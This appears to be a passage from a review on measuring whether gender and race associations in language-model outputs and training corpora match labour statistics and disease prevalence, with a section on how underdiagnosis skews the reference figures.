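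All ten models ranked the jobs more as people do than as the labour figures do. Tau ranged from 0.46 to 0.74 with people's ratings and from 0.34 to 0.66 with the labour figures. The gap was as small as 0.03 for GPT-4o and as large as 0.12 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. (One possible reason for part of it is that the ratings distinguish "writer" from "author", while the labour survey has one category for both.)

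The models ranked the jobs by share of men in roughly the right order, but they made far too many characters women. Averaged over the jobs, the share of male characters was 14 to 29 percentage points below men's share of the workforce, and even further below the level people's ratings implied. These averages may understate the typical error, since any job with too many men offsets one with too many women. By contrast, GPT-2 XL, an older model without the later training that makes models follow instructions and suit human preferences, made the main character male in 82% of its stories.

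van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, looked at what happens inside each job. They had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium write more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. The models rarely produced a mix. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, and GPT-4 did so 99% of the time. If 60% of the workers in a job are women, always writing "female" is the best guess about any one worker, but it is 40 points off as a picture of the workforce.

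In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and job, the model gave most workers the gender that is the minority in the real job. In 20 of those 27, it made most workers women in a job held mostly by men. All four models made most chefs women, although most real chefs are men and Kotek and colleagues had chosen "chef" as a stereotypically male job.

Image generators often err in the opposite direction, as the figures that *Newer Is Not Fairer* gives for four image models show:

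| Job | Women in the US workforce | Women in profiles written by language models | Women in images from the four image models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 23% | 59–100% (four models) | – |
| Software developer | 20% | 85% (Gemini 2.5) | – |
| Engineer | 15% | 78% (Gemini 2.5) | 3–4% |
| Scientist | 48% | – | 1–18% |

Van der Linden and colleagues use a regression to separate two sources of error. The intercept measures the shift, which is how far the models over- or understate women's share of a job where that share is typical. The slope measures how much the models exaggerate the differences between jobs, and all four did so slightly. The estimates of the shift are harder to trust because they depend on how the regression is fitted. A single fit to all the models shows them understating women's share by 6.1 points, but separate fits show three of the four overstating it by 7 to 11 points.

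The team also compared the profiles with labour figures for race, and found white workers underrepresented by about 31 percentage points on average and Black workers by 9. Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 points and Asian workers by 12. Part of the white shortfall probably arises because the labour survey can count a person as both Hispanic and white, while the models almost always gave one label. If the survey counted 80% of a job's workers as white, and 30% of all its workers as both white and Hispanic, a model that labelled that 30% only as Hispanic would show 50% white workers, even if its profiles otherwise matched the workforce. This difference in labelling can't explain why Gemini made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic.

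Gadhia and colleagues traced where the excess of women arises during training. They gave OLMo 3 an occupation and a level of education, asked for a story about the worker, and compared the characters' genders with 2025 labour figures for 15 jobs. Even before fine-tuning, the model overrepresented women in most of these jobs. Every later stage raised the odds of a female character, until they were 3.14 times those of the original model. That would take a job from 40% women to about 68%. Yet carpenters and mechanics stayed overwhelmingly male, and the final model's characters were still least often women in the most male-dominated jobs. A correlation would miss most of this change, because a shift that affects all jobs alike leaves it largely unchanged.

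Newer models can also come close to employment figures for a single job. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) reports that 97.9% of GPT-4o's fictional nurses were women, while GPT-5's were 85.8% women, 12.0% men and 2.2% non-binary. About 87% of American registered nurses are women, so GPT-5 was nearly exact. For the smaller GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, the share of women was above 91%. Accuracy on one job is weak evidence of accuracy on others, and GPT-5, released in 2025, is no longer a current model.

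Some tests can't show whether a model's job associations are accurate because they only sort jobs into two groups. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) divided 80 occupations into female and male groups by their share of women, and found that nearly all of 22 models favoured "she" for the female group and "he" for the male group. A model that reproduced the labour figures perfectly would show the same pattern.

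### Choosing the reference figure

An analyst with a good error measure still has to choose which labour figure to compare the association with, and that choice can change whether the association counts as correct.

A job word rarely matches a survey category exactly. Gadhia and colleagues compared "scientist" with all life, physical and social science occupations. *Newer Is Not Fairer* puts women at 46% of cleaners, but "cleaner" can refer to janitors, who are mostly men, or hotel maids, who are mostly women. The image models showed 8% to 20% of cleaners as women, which is a much smaller error if they were drawing janitors. A study should therefore publish the category it used for each word.

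English text comes from many countries, so no national survey is obviously the right one to compare it with. Thaler and colleagues chose American figures because Dolma is mainly English and largely Western. The choice is easier for a language spoken mainly in one country. *FinGPT* (2023) reports that a Finnish model, prompted to complete sentences of the form "The name of the [occupation] was", broadly reproduced the gender balance in Finland's own statistics.

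*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared American with global figures for its list of 75 professions. The professions fell into the same male, female and balanced groups with either set of figures, although the team had used language models to look the figures up. Broad groups like these are less likely to differ between countries than exact percentages are. If women were 46% of doctors in one country and 70% in another, a text that implied 58% would be off by 12 points for both.

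A labour figure describes one year, but a corpus can contain decades of writing. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the Google News text covers a period of time, so 2015 figures do not match it exactly. The mismatch can be serious for older text. A book from the 1950s may describe the workforce of its time correctly and still show far too many men compared with today's. Figures from the year of writing are the right reference for judging the writer, but a model's output about jobs today should be compared with current figures.

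Small differences between employment figures also matter. Rudinger and colleagues put women at 38.5% of managers, using figures for 2015. The paper that introduced the WinoBias tests, also titled *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) before its subtitle, gives 43%, using figures for 2017. The workforce is unlikely to have changed that much in two years, so the teams probably matched "manager" to different categories. A text in which 41% of managers were women would have too many by the first figure and too few by the second.

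Whether an association matches employment figures can depend on whether the figures cover the whole workforce or only new entrants. Labour surveys count everyone in a job, including people who entered it 40 years ago. Imagine a profession with 100,000 members, of whom 30% are women. Each year 3,000 people retire, 10% of them women, and 3,000 join, 55% of them women. A text that portrayed half of the profession's members as women today would be 20 percentage points too high for the whole workforce and 5 points too low for new entrants. After ten years at these rates, women would make up 43.5% of the profession.

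The right employment figure for comparison depends on whom the text describes. The mix of people in an article about experienced surgeons should resemble the whole workforce, while the mix in a careers guide for students should resemble the people now entering training. Labour surveys usually give only the total, so an analyst who needs the figure for entrants has to look for enrolment or licensing data. Discrimination may have shaped either figure.

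Some analysts check only whether a model's output matches the majority in a job, so they must decide what share counts as a majority. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that the image generator Midjourney drew a woman for 11 of 67 occupations when the prompt gave only the job's name. Eight of the 11 had a published labour figure, and in seven of those, women's share of the jobs was above 47.1%, their share of all employed Americans. Science, where women's share is 48%, leans female by that standard but male by the more common standard of 50%.

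Even with a suitable reference figure, the comparison checks only women's share of each job, so a text or model could match it and still misrepresent women's ages. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that women appear younger than men across occupations, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce.

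## Is a disease association correct if it matches prevalence?

Doctors diagnose lupus far more often in women than in men, so a text or model that links lupus with women has the direction right. Researchers check such links against disease statistics, much as they check job associations against labour figures. The check is harder for diseases because two statistics, prevalence and patient mix, can rank groups in opposite orders. Patient mix is each group's share of all people with the disease, so it also depends on the group's size. For example, Indigenous Americans have a very high prevalence of diabetes but make up only a small share of US diabetes patients.

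### Matching the direction

The simplest test checks only whether an association is in the right direction. In *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories*, Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues (2021) call a gender association "accurate" if a disease's embedding is closer to the gender with the higher rate in the medical literature. They call it "conflicting" if the literature doesn't support the association. They examined two sets of embeddings trained on intensive-care notes from an American hospital. "Breast cancer" and "anxiety" were closer to female words, which agrees with the literature. "Depression" was closer to male words, although doctors diagnose major depression more often in women.

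The study's overall bias score averages the absolute value of each term's cosine with the gender direction, so a correct association with women raises the score as much as an equally strong mistaken association with men. The BioWordVec embeddings scored higher than the clinical-BERT embeddings for mental disorders, sexually transmitted diseases and personality traits. This shows that BioWordVec has stronger gender associations in those categories, not that it has more mistaken ones.

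An association can also count as "accurate" however strong it is, so embeddings that treated lupus as a disease only women get would pass the test. For mental illness, Sogancioglu and colleagues undermine their own use of prevalence as the reference. They argue that women's higher rates of diagnosis come from social and statistical bias, so a lean towards women would be conflicting too. By that argument, neither direction would be accurate for "depression".

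The hospital's patient mix, which was only 44% women, may explain some of the conflicting results. If 10% of the women and 8% of the men had depression, depression would be more prevalent among women, but slightly more of the patients with depression would be men (44.8 men and 44 women per 1,000 patients). Embeddings trained on the hospital's notes could therefore associate depression more with men and still reflect its patients correctly.

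### Race terms near 18 diseases

*Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) counted how often the names of 18 diseases appeared near words for a gender or race in RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens that resembles the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model. In the main analysis, a pair counted if the group term appeared within 50 words of the disease.

Gender terms appeared near 43% of the disease mentions, but race terms appeared near only 8%. (The counts printed beside these percentages imply different totals, about 20 million and 12 million mentions, so both figures are approximate.) The table shows how the race terms divided among the groups:

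| Group | Share of race terms near diseases | Share of US population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 37.7% | 57.8% | 0.65 |
| Black | 45.7% | 12.1% | 3.8 |
| Hispanic | 7.9% | 18.7% | 0.42 |
| Asian | 5.6% | 5.9% | 0.94 |
| Native American | 2.3% | 0.7% | 3.4 |
| Pacific Islander | 0.9% | 0.2% | 4.5 |

The general population is a poor reference for diseases that affect some groups more than others, so the team also compared each disease with estimates of its actual patients. Black people were still overrepresented for every disease except hepatitis B.

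Hansen and colleagues offer several explanations. One is the colour sense of "black", but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because "white" has the same problem. Another is that writers tend to leave white people's race unstated, as Field and colleagues found on Wikipedia. A rough calculation shows how strong that habit would have to be. If the people in these passages had the same racial mix as the country, writers would need to name a Black person's race 5.8 times as often as a white person's to produce the shares in the table:

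(45.70 / 12.05) / (37.66 / 57.84) = 5.8

The study didn't measure this ratio, but 92% of the disease mentions have no race term nearby, so such a habit could be common. The team also suggests that American writing about race focuses on Black and white people and neglects other groups, which would fit the low figure for Hispanic people.

Matching the population can also mislead. The Asian share looks almost perfect in the table, but Asian terms appeared too rarely near tuberculosis and slightly too often near hepatitis B.

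Hansen and colleagues would judge a disease association by the model's purpose and by the association's effect on its output. They do not think that text should match the population, or that any "ideal distribution" exists. If the race terms in RedPajama followed population shares, terms for Pacific Islanders would fall from 0.9% of the total to 0.2%, and a model might rarely mention the group. Removing every demographic term would also remove useful medical knowledge.

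That effect is hard to predict from the counts. Black people were slightly overrepresented near hypertension in the text but greatly overrepresented in the hypertension cases that GPT-4 wrote. Hispanic people were underrepresented near tuberculosis in the text but overrepresented in GPT-4's tuberculosis cases. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a strong association from a few passages, or may connect a group to a disease through a third subject, such as poverty. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, which may also differ from RedPajama.

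### Rankings in text and in a national survey

*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) extended the count to 89 diseases in the Pile, using an updated version of the RedPajama study's software. This time, white people were the most frequently mentioned group for 87 of the 89 diseases. The corpus, the diseases and the keywords had all changed, so it isn't clear what reversed the order. The team tried software that could tell "white" people from "white blood cells" but dropped it because it was too slow for so much text. Without that step, neither study can establish which race writers mention most often near diseases.

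Finding reference figures was also difficult. Medical students searched for the rates of each disease by race and gender. After about two thirds of the list, their figures dated from between 2010 and 2023, and some covered the whole country while others covered a single institution. Only 15 of the 89 diseases had consistent official rates, which came from the National Health Interview Survey, a US government survey. Even this table gives a rate of zero for chronic kidney disease among Indigenous people, which is probably a missing value.

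The team compared rankings with Kendall's tau, the measure that Kotek and colleagues used for jobs. Five racial groups make ten pairs. White people appear most often near "diabetes" in the Pile, followed by Black, Asian, Hispanic and Indigenous people. By prevalence, the order is Indigenous, Hispanic, Black, Asian and white. Only one pair, Black and Asian, is in the same order in both lists. The other nine are reversed, so tau is (1 − 9) / 10, or −0.8. For heart attacks, the order in the Pile is the same, but white people have the highest rate, so tau is 0.2.

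Across the 15 diseases, the published counts and rates give an average tau of about −0.05, which means practically no relationship. The ranking in the text barely changes between diseases. White people come first and Black people second for all 15, and Indigenous people come last for 14, although they have the highest rate for ten. Such a fixed ranking mostly reflects how often the corpus mentions each group in any context.

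### Counts and rates measure different things

The comparison has a flaw that makes the text look worse than it is. The counts from the Pile are totals, which are higher for larger groups, while the survey gives rates per 10,000 people, which ignore group size. Multiplying each rate by the group's share of the population gives a rough estimate of the patient mix:

| Group | People with diabetes per 10,000 | Estimated share of people with diabetes | Share of mentions near "diabetes" in the Pile |
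|---|---|---|---|
| White | 860 | 50% | 48% |
| Black | 1,310 | 16% | 27% |
| Hispanic | 1,320 | 25% | 9% |
| Asian | 1,140 | 7% | 11% |
| Indigenous | 2,350 | 2% | 5% |

The estimate uses the population shares from the RedPajama study and is only approximate, because the survey rates are adjusted for age. But tau rises from −0.8 to 0.6 without any change in the text. The remaining errors are also easier to interpret. The Pile mentions Black people too often and Hispanic people far too rarely. An analyst who prefers prevalence can divide the co-occurrences by each group's total mentions in the corpus, as PMI does.

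Even in the right units, a count of mentions does not estimate how many people in a group have a disease. The group term may refer to a doctor or a researcher, as in Hansen and colleagues' example "He discovered ovarian cancer". Most passages do not mention race, and those that do may be about unequal access to care and so name the worst-affected group repeatedly. A mismatch between mentions and prevalence is therefore a reason to read the passages. Hispanic people's low share of mentions near "diabetes" could mean that writers neglect Hispanic patients, use words missing from the keyword list, or don't mention those patients' ethnicity.

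Clinical notes are a partial exception, because each note is about one patient and usually gives the patient's sex. Counting patients in these notes can give a good estimate of the hospital's own patient mix.

### How language models rank the groups

The Cross-Care team tested the models with ten sentence templates, including one that says patients with a certain disease are usually from a certain group in America. They filled in every combination of disease and group, averaged each model's raw scores over the ten templates, and ranked the groups by the result. They then compared these rankings with the survey.

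Two families of models, Pythia and Mamba, were trained only on the Pile. The tau between their rankings and the survey's was near zero at every model size, for both race and gender. Their rankings were usually somewhat closer to the Pile's own counts. The team also tested popular models of the time, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5, in four languages. Tau ranged from −0.73 to 0.33, with a median of −0.05. Further training on medical text or human preferences did not bring the rankings closer to real prevalence.

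The template about what patients are "usually" like describes the patient mix, while the survey figures describe prevalence. A model that ranked white people first for diabetes would be right about the sentence but wrong by the team's standard. This mismatch can't account for every model's errors, however. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 ranked Asian people first and Hispanic people last for all 15 diseases. Asian people have the lowest rate for 11 of these diseases and make up about 6% of the population, so the ranking is badly wrong by either standard. Since the model gave the same ranking for arthritis and COVID-19, it was probably responding to the group's name more than to the disease.

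The Qwen models also gave different results for translations of the same sentences, strongly favouring Asian people in English and Chinese but Black people in Spanish and French. Chen and colleagues had no good explanation for this.

With only two genders, tau for one disease is either 1 or −1, so an average of zero means that half the answers are right. According to the published figures, the Pile more often mentions the gender with the higher rate for 11 of the 15 diseases, though always answering "men" would be right for nine. Llama 3 ranked women first for all 15 and was right for six.

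### Patients written by GPT-4 and later models

A mismatch is easier to interpret when a model writes descriptions of patients. Each description contains one patient with the disease, so the analyst can count the patients in each group and compare the result with the demographics of real patients, without guessing whether "he" refers to the patient or the doctor.

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, did this for the same 18 diseases that Hansen and colleagues later counted. They wrote ten prompts asking for a short description of a patient, including demographic details, and ran each 100 times per disease. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, 966 of the 1,000 generated patients were Black, 835 were women and 810 were Black women. The disease is more common in Black people and in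 women, but Emily Alsentzer, one of the researchers, said in a Brigham and Women's Hospital release that Black women are "not 81% of all patients".

Two separate exaggerations would produce almost exactly this 81%, since 96.6% of 83.5% is 80.7%. The result is therefore not evidence that GPT-4 had learned a special link between sarcoidosis and Black women beyond the disease's links with Black people and with women.

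When GPT-4 stated a gender, it also made 97% of its rheumatoid arthritis patients and 96% of its multiple sclerosis patients women. About three quarters of real patients with each disease are women. For diseases that affect men and women about equally, such as colon cancer, it wrote mostly about men. It generally included too few Hispanic and Asian patients, but too many in cases of tuberculosis and hepatitis B.

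Simple instructions did not correct this. Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to consider how common the disease was in each group, but the results hardly changed. When they asked it to avoid bias, it overrepresented women and Black patients for every disease.

The problem persisted in models newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025 that work through a problem before answering. They generated 36,000 descriptions and specified that the patients were from the United States. For the typical disease, o3-mini overstated the share of Black patients by 44 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 by 31, compared with 15 for GPT-4. At least one racial group was off by more than 20 points for 14 of the 18 diseases in o3-mini and 16 in DeepSeek-R1,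 compared with 12 in GPT-4.

Docking and colleagues suggest that the models may write prototypical cases instead of a representative sample. A teacher who needs a single example of a disease may reasonably choose a typical patient. If a model describes a typical patient 1,000 times, the cases are unrepresentative as a group, even though each one is reasonable.

But "typical" can mean the most common kind of patient or a patient from the group at highest risk. White people are the largest group of Americans with hypertension, while Black people have the highest rate. A model that always chose the most common patient would write about white people, so the excess of Black patients in models' hypertension cases suggests that models often choose the group at highest risk. The visible reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 supports this. In a sample of 20 cases, it used phrases such as "more prevalent in" to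 choose a patient's demographics but never referred to figures. The sample is small, and visible reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

### Eight men for every woman with a heart attack

In *Women do not have heart attacks!*, Ducel, Hiebel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven open models on 2,048 real clinical cases in French, of which 51% described men and 48% women. They then used the models to generate 21,000 cases of ten disorders. A third of the prompts specified a man, a third a woman, and a third no gender. Software identified each patient's gender from French grammar and agreed with a human reader on 98% of a sample.

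When the prompt gave no gender, 64% of the cases described men and 34% described women. For heart attacks, the models wrote 8.1 times as many cases about men as about women, whereas the real ratio is 1.5. Converted into shares, the published ratios give these results:

| Disorder | Men among actual patients | Men among generated patients, no gender in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 60% | 89% |
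| Sickle-cell anaemia | 47% | 87% |
| Bladder cancer | 80% | 83% |
| COVID-19 | 62% | 79% |
| Colon cancer | 50% | 76% |
| Depression | 33% | 64% |
| Prostate cancer | 100% | 89% |
| Ovarian cancer | 0% | 13% |
| Breast cancer | 1% | 11% |

A match with prevalence can prove little. For bladder cancer, the share of men the models generated is within three points of the real share, but they generated a similar share for sickle-cell anaemia, which affects men and women about equally. The match for bladder cancer may come from a general tendency to generate male patients, which happens to fit this disease.

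The cases used for fine-tuning were almost evenly split between men and women, so they did not cause the preference. French grammar may have contributed, because writers often use the masculine "le patient" for a patient of unknown gender. The prompts also included an age and clinical details from real cases. If those details are more common in men, the correct share of men would be higher than the national figure. Neither explanation seems likely to account for a model that describes patients with ovarian cancer as men.

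Ducel and colleagues recommend stating the gender in the prompt, which lets the user decide the mix. The models wrote about the requested gender in about 88% of cases. They did worst on breast cancer, where 24% of the cases either changed the patient's gender or left it ambiguous, and most of these changed a man into a woman. When a user asks for a man with breast cancer and the model writes about a woman, the error is clear without any statistics, because men do get breast cancer.

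When a prompt doesn't specify patient demographics, the team considers neither an even split nor the real patient mix an ideal target. An even split would be absurd for prostate cancer, and official figures may be too low for groups that doctors underdiagnose. The right mix also depends on the use. A hospital planning its services needs a realistic set of patients, while a medical school might deliberately include more cases of heart attacks in women so that students learn to recognise them.

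### Larger models and smaller differences

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, tested whether larger models produce more realistic patients. They used seven open models from the Qwen, Llama 2 and Yi families to generate 140,000 synthetic health records covering 20 diseases. They measured bias as a group's share of the generated records minus its share of real American patients.

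The larger models wrote more complete records, but their gender ratios were usually more extreme. The table gives women's share of the records that state a gender, for three sizes of Qwen:

| Disease | Actual patients | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lupus | 89% | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| Major depression | 63% | 74% | 89% | 99% |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 49% | 67% | 9% | 1% |
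| Hypertension | 48% | 49% | 5% | 2% |
| HIV | 19% | 42% | under 1% | under 1% |

These percentages exclude records that don't state a gender, whereas Huang and colleagues included them in the total. The choice matters for the smallest model, which often omitted the gender. By their measure, this model underrepresented women with lupus by 12 percentage points, but among the records that state a gender, women's share is almost exactly right.

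The largest model in the table behaves as if it always chose one gender for each disease. Van der Linden and colleagues found the same pattern in profiles of workers. In both cases, a model that always chooses the majority gender overstates that gender's share by the real share of the minority. This error can't exceed 11 points for lupus, but it can reach 48 for hypertension. The largest errors therefore occur where the real gender difference is smallest, and a large error does not show that the model associates that disease especially strongly with one gender.

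The models may not switch to writing mainly about women at exactly 50%. None of the diseases had a female share between 50% and 63%, so the data don't show where the switch happens. For Huntington disease, which affects the sexes equally, most models wrote mainly about men. The largest Yi model wrote about slightly more men than women with depression, although most people with depression are women. The French models made the same error for depression and osteoporosis.

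The trend with model size was not statistically significant, and it had exceptions. In the largest Yi model's output, 78% of multiple sclerosis patients were women, close to the real 76%. Race followed no simple pattern. Black patients made up 1% of the smaller Yi model's hypertension cases and 77% of the larger one's, compared with a reference figure of about 15%. All these models were small or are now outdated, so the study is more useful as evidence that completeness and accuracy can diverge than as a guide to current systems.

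### Plausible patients in an impossible population

Unlike the studies of written cases, which start from a disease and check who the patients are, Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, started from a description of a person and checked how ill the model portrayed them as being. The audit tested 120 combinations of race, gender identity, income level and relationship status on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7, chosen as inexpensive models that a large simulation project might use. Each model received every combination 30 times as a clinician's notes and 30 times as a self-description, for 28,800 responses in total.

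The models filled in several mental health questionnaires for each person. The main one was the PHQ-8, which covers eight symptoms of depression and is scored from 0 to 24. The models were instructed to answer according to the statistical likelihood of symptoms in the person's group. Keough compared the scores with those of American adults in NHANES, a national health survey, from 2005 to 2018. No reliable national figures exist for transgender people, so the main comparison used only the cisgender profiles.

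Every simulated group with a reference figure scored too high, by 2.8 to 5.5 points. A score of 10 or more is a common threshold for considering treatment, and 18.2% of the simulated people reached it, compared with 7.5% of adults in the survey. Yet none of the 14,400 simulated cisgender people scored in the severe range, 20 or more, compared with about 0.6% of adults.

The racial differences did not match either:

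| Difference in average PHQ-8 score | National survey | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Black minus white | +0.33 | −0.13 |
| Hispanic minus white | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| Asian minus white | −0.76 | −1.07 |

The first two simulated differences are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Two models gave Black people higher scores than white people and two gave them lower ones, a disagreement that the averages hide. The real differences are also small on a 24-point scale, so the general inflation would matter more to a clinic that planned its services from these simulations, while a researcher studying racial disparities would be more concerned about the missing differences.

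Some of the inflation may come from the choice of reference population. The prompts described a screening, and people at a clinic score higher than the general population. Keough estimates that about half of the excess would remain in a comparison with ordinary primary-care patients. Depression has also become more common since the survey years, but using newer figures reduces the excess by only about one point. The racial comparison is less vulnerable to these problems because an error that raises every group's score equally doesn't change the differences between groups.

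The test of GPT-4 and the depression audit found opposite errors. GPT-4 exaggerated the racial difference in sarcoidosis when choosing a patient for the disease, while the models in the audit failed to reproduce two real racial differences when estimating symptoms for a given person. The models and conditions differed, so this doesn't prove that one model would make both errors. But a good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

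A clinician who reviewed the cases one at a time would miss nearly all of this, because few of the patients would look impossible individually. The standard American criteria for major depression require either low mood or a loss of interest, and 97.3% of the simulated people with elevated scores met that requirement.

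## What if the reference figures are themselves skewed?

Official disease figures often count only the people doctors have diagnosed, which leaves out some who are sick. If doctors miss a disease more often in women than in men, the figures will understate women's share of cases, and a text that makes the same mistake will look accurate. An analyst therefore has to distinguish among the people who have a disease, those doctors diagnose, those researchers study and those writers mention.

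### How a wrong text can match the records

Suppose a disease affects 1,000 men and 1,000 women, but doctors diagnose 80% of the men and 50% of the women. Medical records will show 800 men and 500 women, so about 62% of the recorded patients will be men. If an analyst uses these records as the reference, a text in which 62% of the patients are men will seem accurate. A text with equal numbers of men and women will seem to underrepresent men by about 12 percentage points, even though it correctly reflects who has the disease.

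The calculation is simpler with ratios of men to women:

Ratio in the records = true ratio × (men's diagnosis rate / women's diagnosis rate) = 1 × (0.8 / 0.5) = 1.6

Research and writing can each multiply the ratio by another factor. If researchers enrol diagnosed men 1.5 times as readily as diagnosed women, the ratio among participants is 1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4, which is 71% men. A text that described the participants accurately would be 9 points above the records but 21 points above the true share, so a comparison with the records would reveal less than half of the error. The factors can also cancel out. If researchers enrolled diagnosed women 1.6 times as readily as diagnosed men, the share of men among participants would match the true share but would look wrong when compared with the records.

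### Heart attacks in women

Doctors diagnose a heart attack, or myocardial infarction, partly by measuring troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The upper limit for healthy men is about twice the limit for healthy women, so a single cut-off can miss heart attacks in women. Shah, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women*, gave two troponin tests to 1,126 patients with suspected heart problems at an Edinburgh hospital. Two cardiologists then classified the patients using three different cut-offs, in nanograms per litre:

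| Test and cut-off | Women with a heart attack | Men with a heart attack | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older test, 50 for everyone | 55 | 117 | 68% |
| Newer test, 26 for everyone | 80 | 142 | 64% |
| Newer test, 16 for women and 34 for men | 111 | 131 | 54% |

The table covers type 1 heart attacks, which exclude those caused by another strain on the heart, such as anaemia. Men's share fell by 14 percentage points even though the patients were the same throughout.

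A lower cut-off always produces more diagnoses, so the extra ones need separate evidence that they are valid. Of the 56 women whom only the newer test identified, 25% died or had another heart attack within a year, compared with 24% of women whom both tests identified and 4% of women without a heart attack. The extra diagnoses therefore seem to reflect a real risk. But the doctors of these 56 women did not see the newer test's results and rarely referred the women to a cardiologist, which may have made their outcomes worse.

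*Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Lee, Ferry and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger trial, of 48,282 patients at ten Scottish hospitals, that found a smaller shift. The newer test with separate cut-offs raised the number of type 1 heart attacks diagnosed from 1,609 to 2,010 in women and from 2,904 to 3,018 in men, so men's share fell from 64% to 60%. Outcomes for women with heart muscle damage did not improve after hospitals adopted the test, and these women still received about half as many treatments as men.

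Cardiologists also disagree about whether separate cut-offs for women and men are better. *Clinical implications of sex-specific upper reference limits for high-sensitivity cardiac troponin I* (Rubini Giménez, Koechlin and colleagues, 2025) reports that switching from one limit to two changed the diagnosis of only 27 patients, or 0.4%. Twelve women gained a diagnosis and 15 men lost one. The team concluded that a single limit is about equally accurate for both sexes and recommended keeping it. In Edinburgh, the corresponding switch had given 31 women a diagnosis and removed it from 11 men, together almost 4% of the patients.

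The main heart associations' new definition of a heart attack uses separate troponin limits for women and men to define heart muscle injury, according to Nedungadi's summary in *Top Things to Know* (2026). The World Heart Federation's *A new definition of heart attack will help improve the diagnosis* (2026) adds that the definition counts several causes more common in women, such as a tear in the wall of a coronary artery, as forms of primary heart attack. Women's share of heart attacks in official figures could therefore rise even if the same people have heart attacks as before.

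Doctors may also miss heart disease long before a heart attack. In *Gender disparities in delayed angina diagnosis*, Mostafa, Sayed and colleagues (2025) used NHANES, the American health survey, to identify people aged 40 or over with angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. Doctors had diagnosed angina or coronary disease in 1,839 men and 1,187 women, so men made up 61% of diagnosed cases. Another 323 men and 551 women had angina according to a standard questionnaire but reported no diagnosis. Including them lowers men's share to 55%. These figures come from raw counts. After weighting and adjustment for age, smoking, insurance and other factors, women's odds of a missed diagnosis were still 2.61 times men's.

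Many of those missed cases may be false alarms. Mostafa and colleagues cite a specificity of 97% for the questionnaire, which means about 3% of people without angina would wrongly test positive. The survey had more than 32,000 participants without a diagnosis, so almost 1,000 of them could be false positives, more than the 874 cases the team counted as missed. The people who later died of heart disease provide better evidence, because their chest pain is more likely to have come from the heart. Among them, women's odds of a missed diagnosis were about three times men's, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.18 to 7.75.

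Some doctors blame missed diagnoses on women's symptoms. *Gender Disparities in Ischemic Heart Disease Management*, a review, describes women as frequently having "non-classical symptoms". Yet among patients in Edinburgh with a heart attack or unstable angina, 82% of the women and 86% of the men had chest pain, a difference that was not statistically significant. A text that links women's heart attacks with unusual symptoms may therefore agree with the medical literature and still exaggerate the difference.

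### Who takes part in research

Santomà, Jambrina and colleagues (2024), in *Sex bias in prospective follow-up observational studies with drugs*, compared the participants in 112 drug studies authorised in Catalonia with global disease estimates. Women had 53% of the world's cardiovascular disease but made up about 37% of the participants in cardiovascular studies. That gap was much the same whether the team averaged the share of women across studies or pooled all the participants. For chronic respiratory disease, however, women had 51% of the cases and made up 42% of participants in the average study but 50% of the pooled participants, so only the first method shows a clear shortage of women.

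A study can also look balanced because its reference figures are skewed in the same way. Agmon, Gillis and colleagues (2022), in *Gender-sensitive word embeddings for healthcare*, compared trial participants with diagnoses at Maccabi, an Israeli health provider. Women made up 30% of participants in cirrhosis trials but 51% of Maccabi's cirrhosis patients. For heart attacks, women were 25% of participants and 24% of diagnosed patients. The heart attack trials look representative, but both figures could be too low if doctors had missed many women's heart attacks.

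Valtadoros, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale automated detection reveals pervasive sex imbalance in biomedical research*, examined about 230,000 human samples from studies of gene activity. Most had no sex label, so the team inferred sex from nine genes, nearly all on the Y chromosome. The method was right for 97% of samples whose sex was known. The team used software to extract disease terms from about 9,000 study descriptions and 5,000 paper titles and abstracts. For each term, they correlated its TF-IDF score in each document with women's share of the samples. A negative correlation means the term is more prominent in research with fewer women.

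The team then checked by hand which of the strongest skews had a known biological justification, as the skew for prostate cancer does. The table shows the percentage of the top terms with no such justification. Microarrays and RNA-Seq are two ways to measure gene activity.

| Source of the terms | Skewed male, no known justification | Skewed female, no known justification |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, microarray | 61% | 17% |
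| Papers, RNA-Seq | 54% | 14% |
| Study descriptions, microarray | 44% | 23% |
| Study descriptions, RNA-Seq | 48% | 14% |

"Myocardial infarction" and "coronary artery disease" leaned male, while "colorectal cancer" and "pancreatic cancer" leaned female. More than half of all the samples appeared to be female, so a term can lean male just because its studies include a smaller share of women than others do, even if most of its samples came from women.

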